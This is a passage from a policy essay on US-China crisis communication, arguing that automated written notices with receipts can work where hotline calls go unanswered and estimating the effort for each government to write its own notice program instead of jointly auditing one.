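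The sceptic is right about the main cause of failure. There is no sign that a software fault stopped the call in any of these cases, and a perfect audit would not have made anyone answer. This is a good reason to spend more on staffing the channel than on its code, and to give the people on duty authority to wake a minister. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

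A written notice can work when a telephone call fails. Somebody has to answer a call, and answering may look like a concession. A machine can receive a notice and return an automatic receipt even while its government publicly refuses to talk. If AI agents broke into another country's infrastructure, officials there could still read the warning. They could ignore it, but they couldn't easily claim that it had never arrived.

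The software matters more when relations are poor. If a faulty program stops sending receipts during a dispute over Taiwan, Washington may assume that Beijing has deliberately cut the channel. Regular drills would help engineers recognise a fault, and an audit should make faults less common. Suspicion of the software could also give either government an excuse to disconnect.

The record also includes some successes. In November 2024, while the United States and China were still arguing over export controls, they agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that naval safety talks followed in Shanghai later that month. This account comes from a Chinese state newspaper.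 The meetings show that contacts can resume after China has cancelled them, but they were arranged in a calm period and do not show that anyone will answer in a crisis.

### When a notice needs no joint audit

The governments can avoid a joint audit of the notice program if each writes its own. They would still have to agree on the specification, exchange pads and test whether each program can read the other's notices.

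Separate programs are enough if the notice meets four conditions:

- The format is simple enough for two teams to implement it separately. They can compare their programs on all 5,256,001 valid notices and a large sample of invalid ones.
- Each government can protect itself from a faulty or hostile message. The receiving program should accept exactly 20 bytes, and its machine should have no connection to other government systems.
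- A false notice would do limited damage. Officials could confirm it by telephone before taking any step that would be hard to reverse.
- A leaked notice would be embarrassing but tolerable, because a weakness in the other government's program or machine could expose it.

The last condition will sometimes fail. A notice that thieves have copied a model could help other criminals if it leaked before the laboratory had fixed the security flaw. The governments could leave such notices out at first, or accept the risk because the notice doesn't name the laboratory or the model.

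The joint work would then take 960 hours for the specification and perhaps two weeks of testing by the same six people, another 480 hours. The total of 1,440 hours is about a third of the effort for a full joint audit, although each government would also have to pay for writing and checking its own program. This is the better way to begin for rivals that want a channel within months. They could add a joint audit later if they decided to share code for encrypted text or private comparison.
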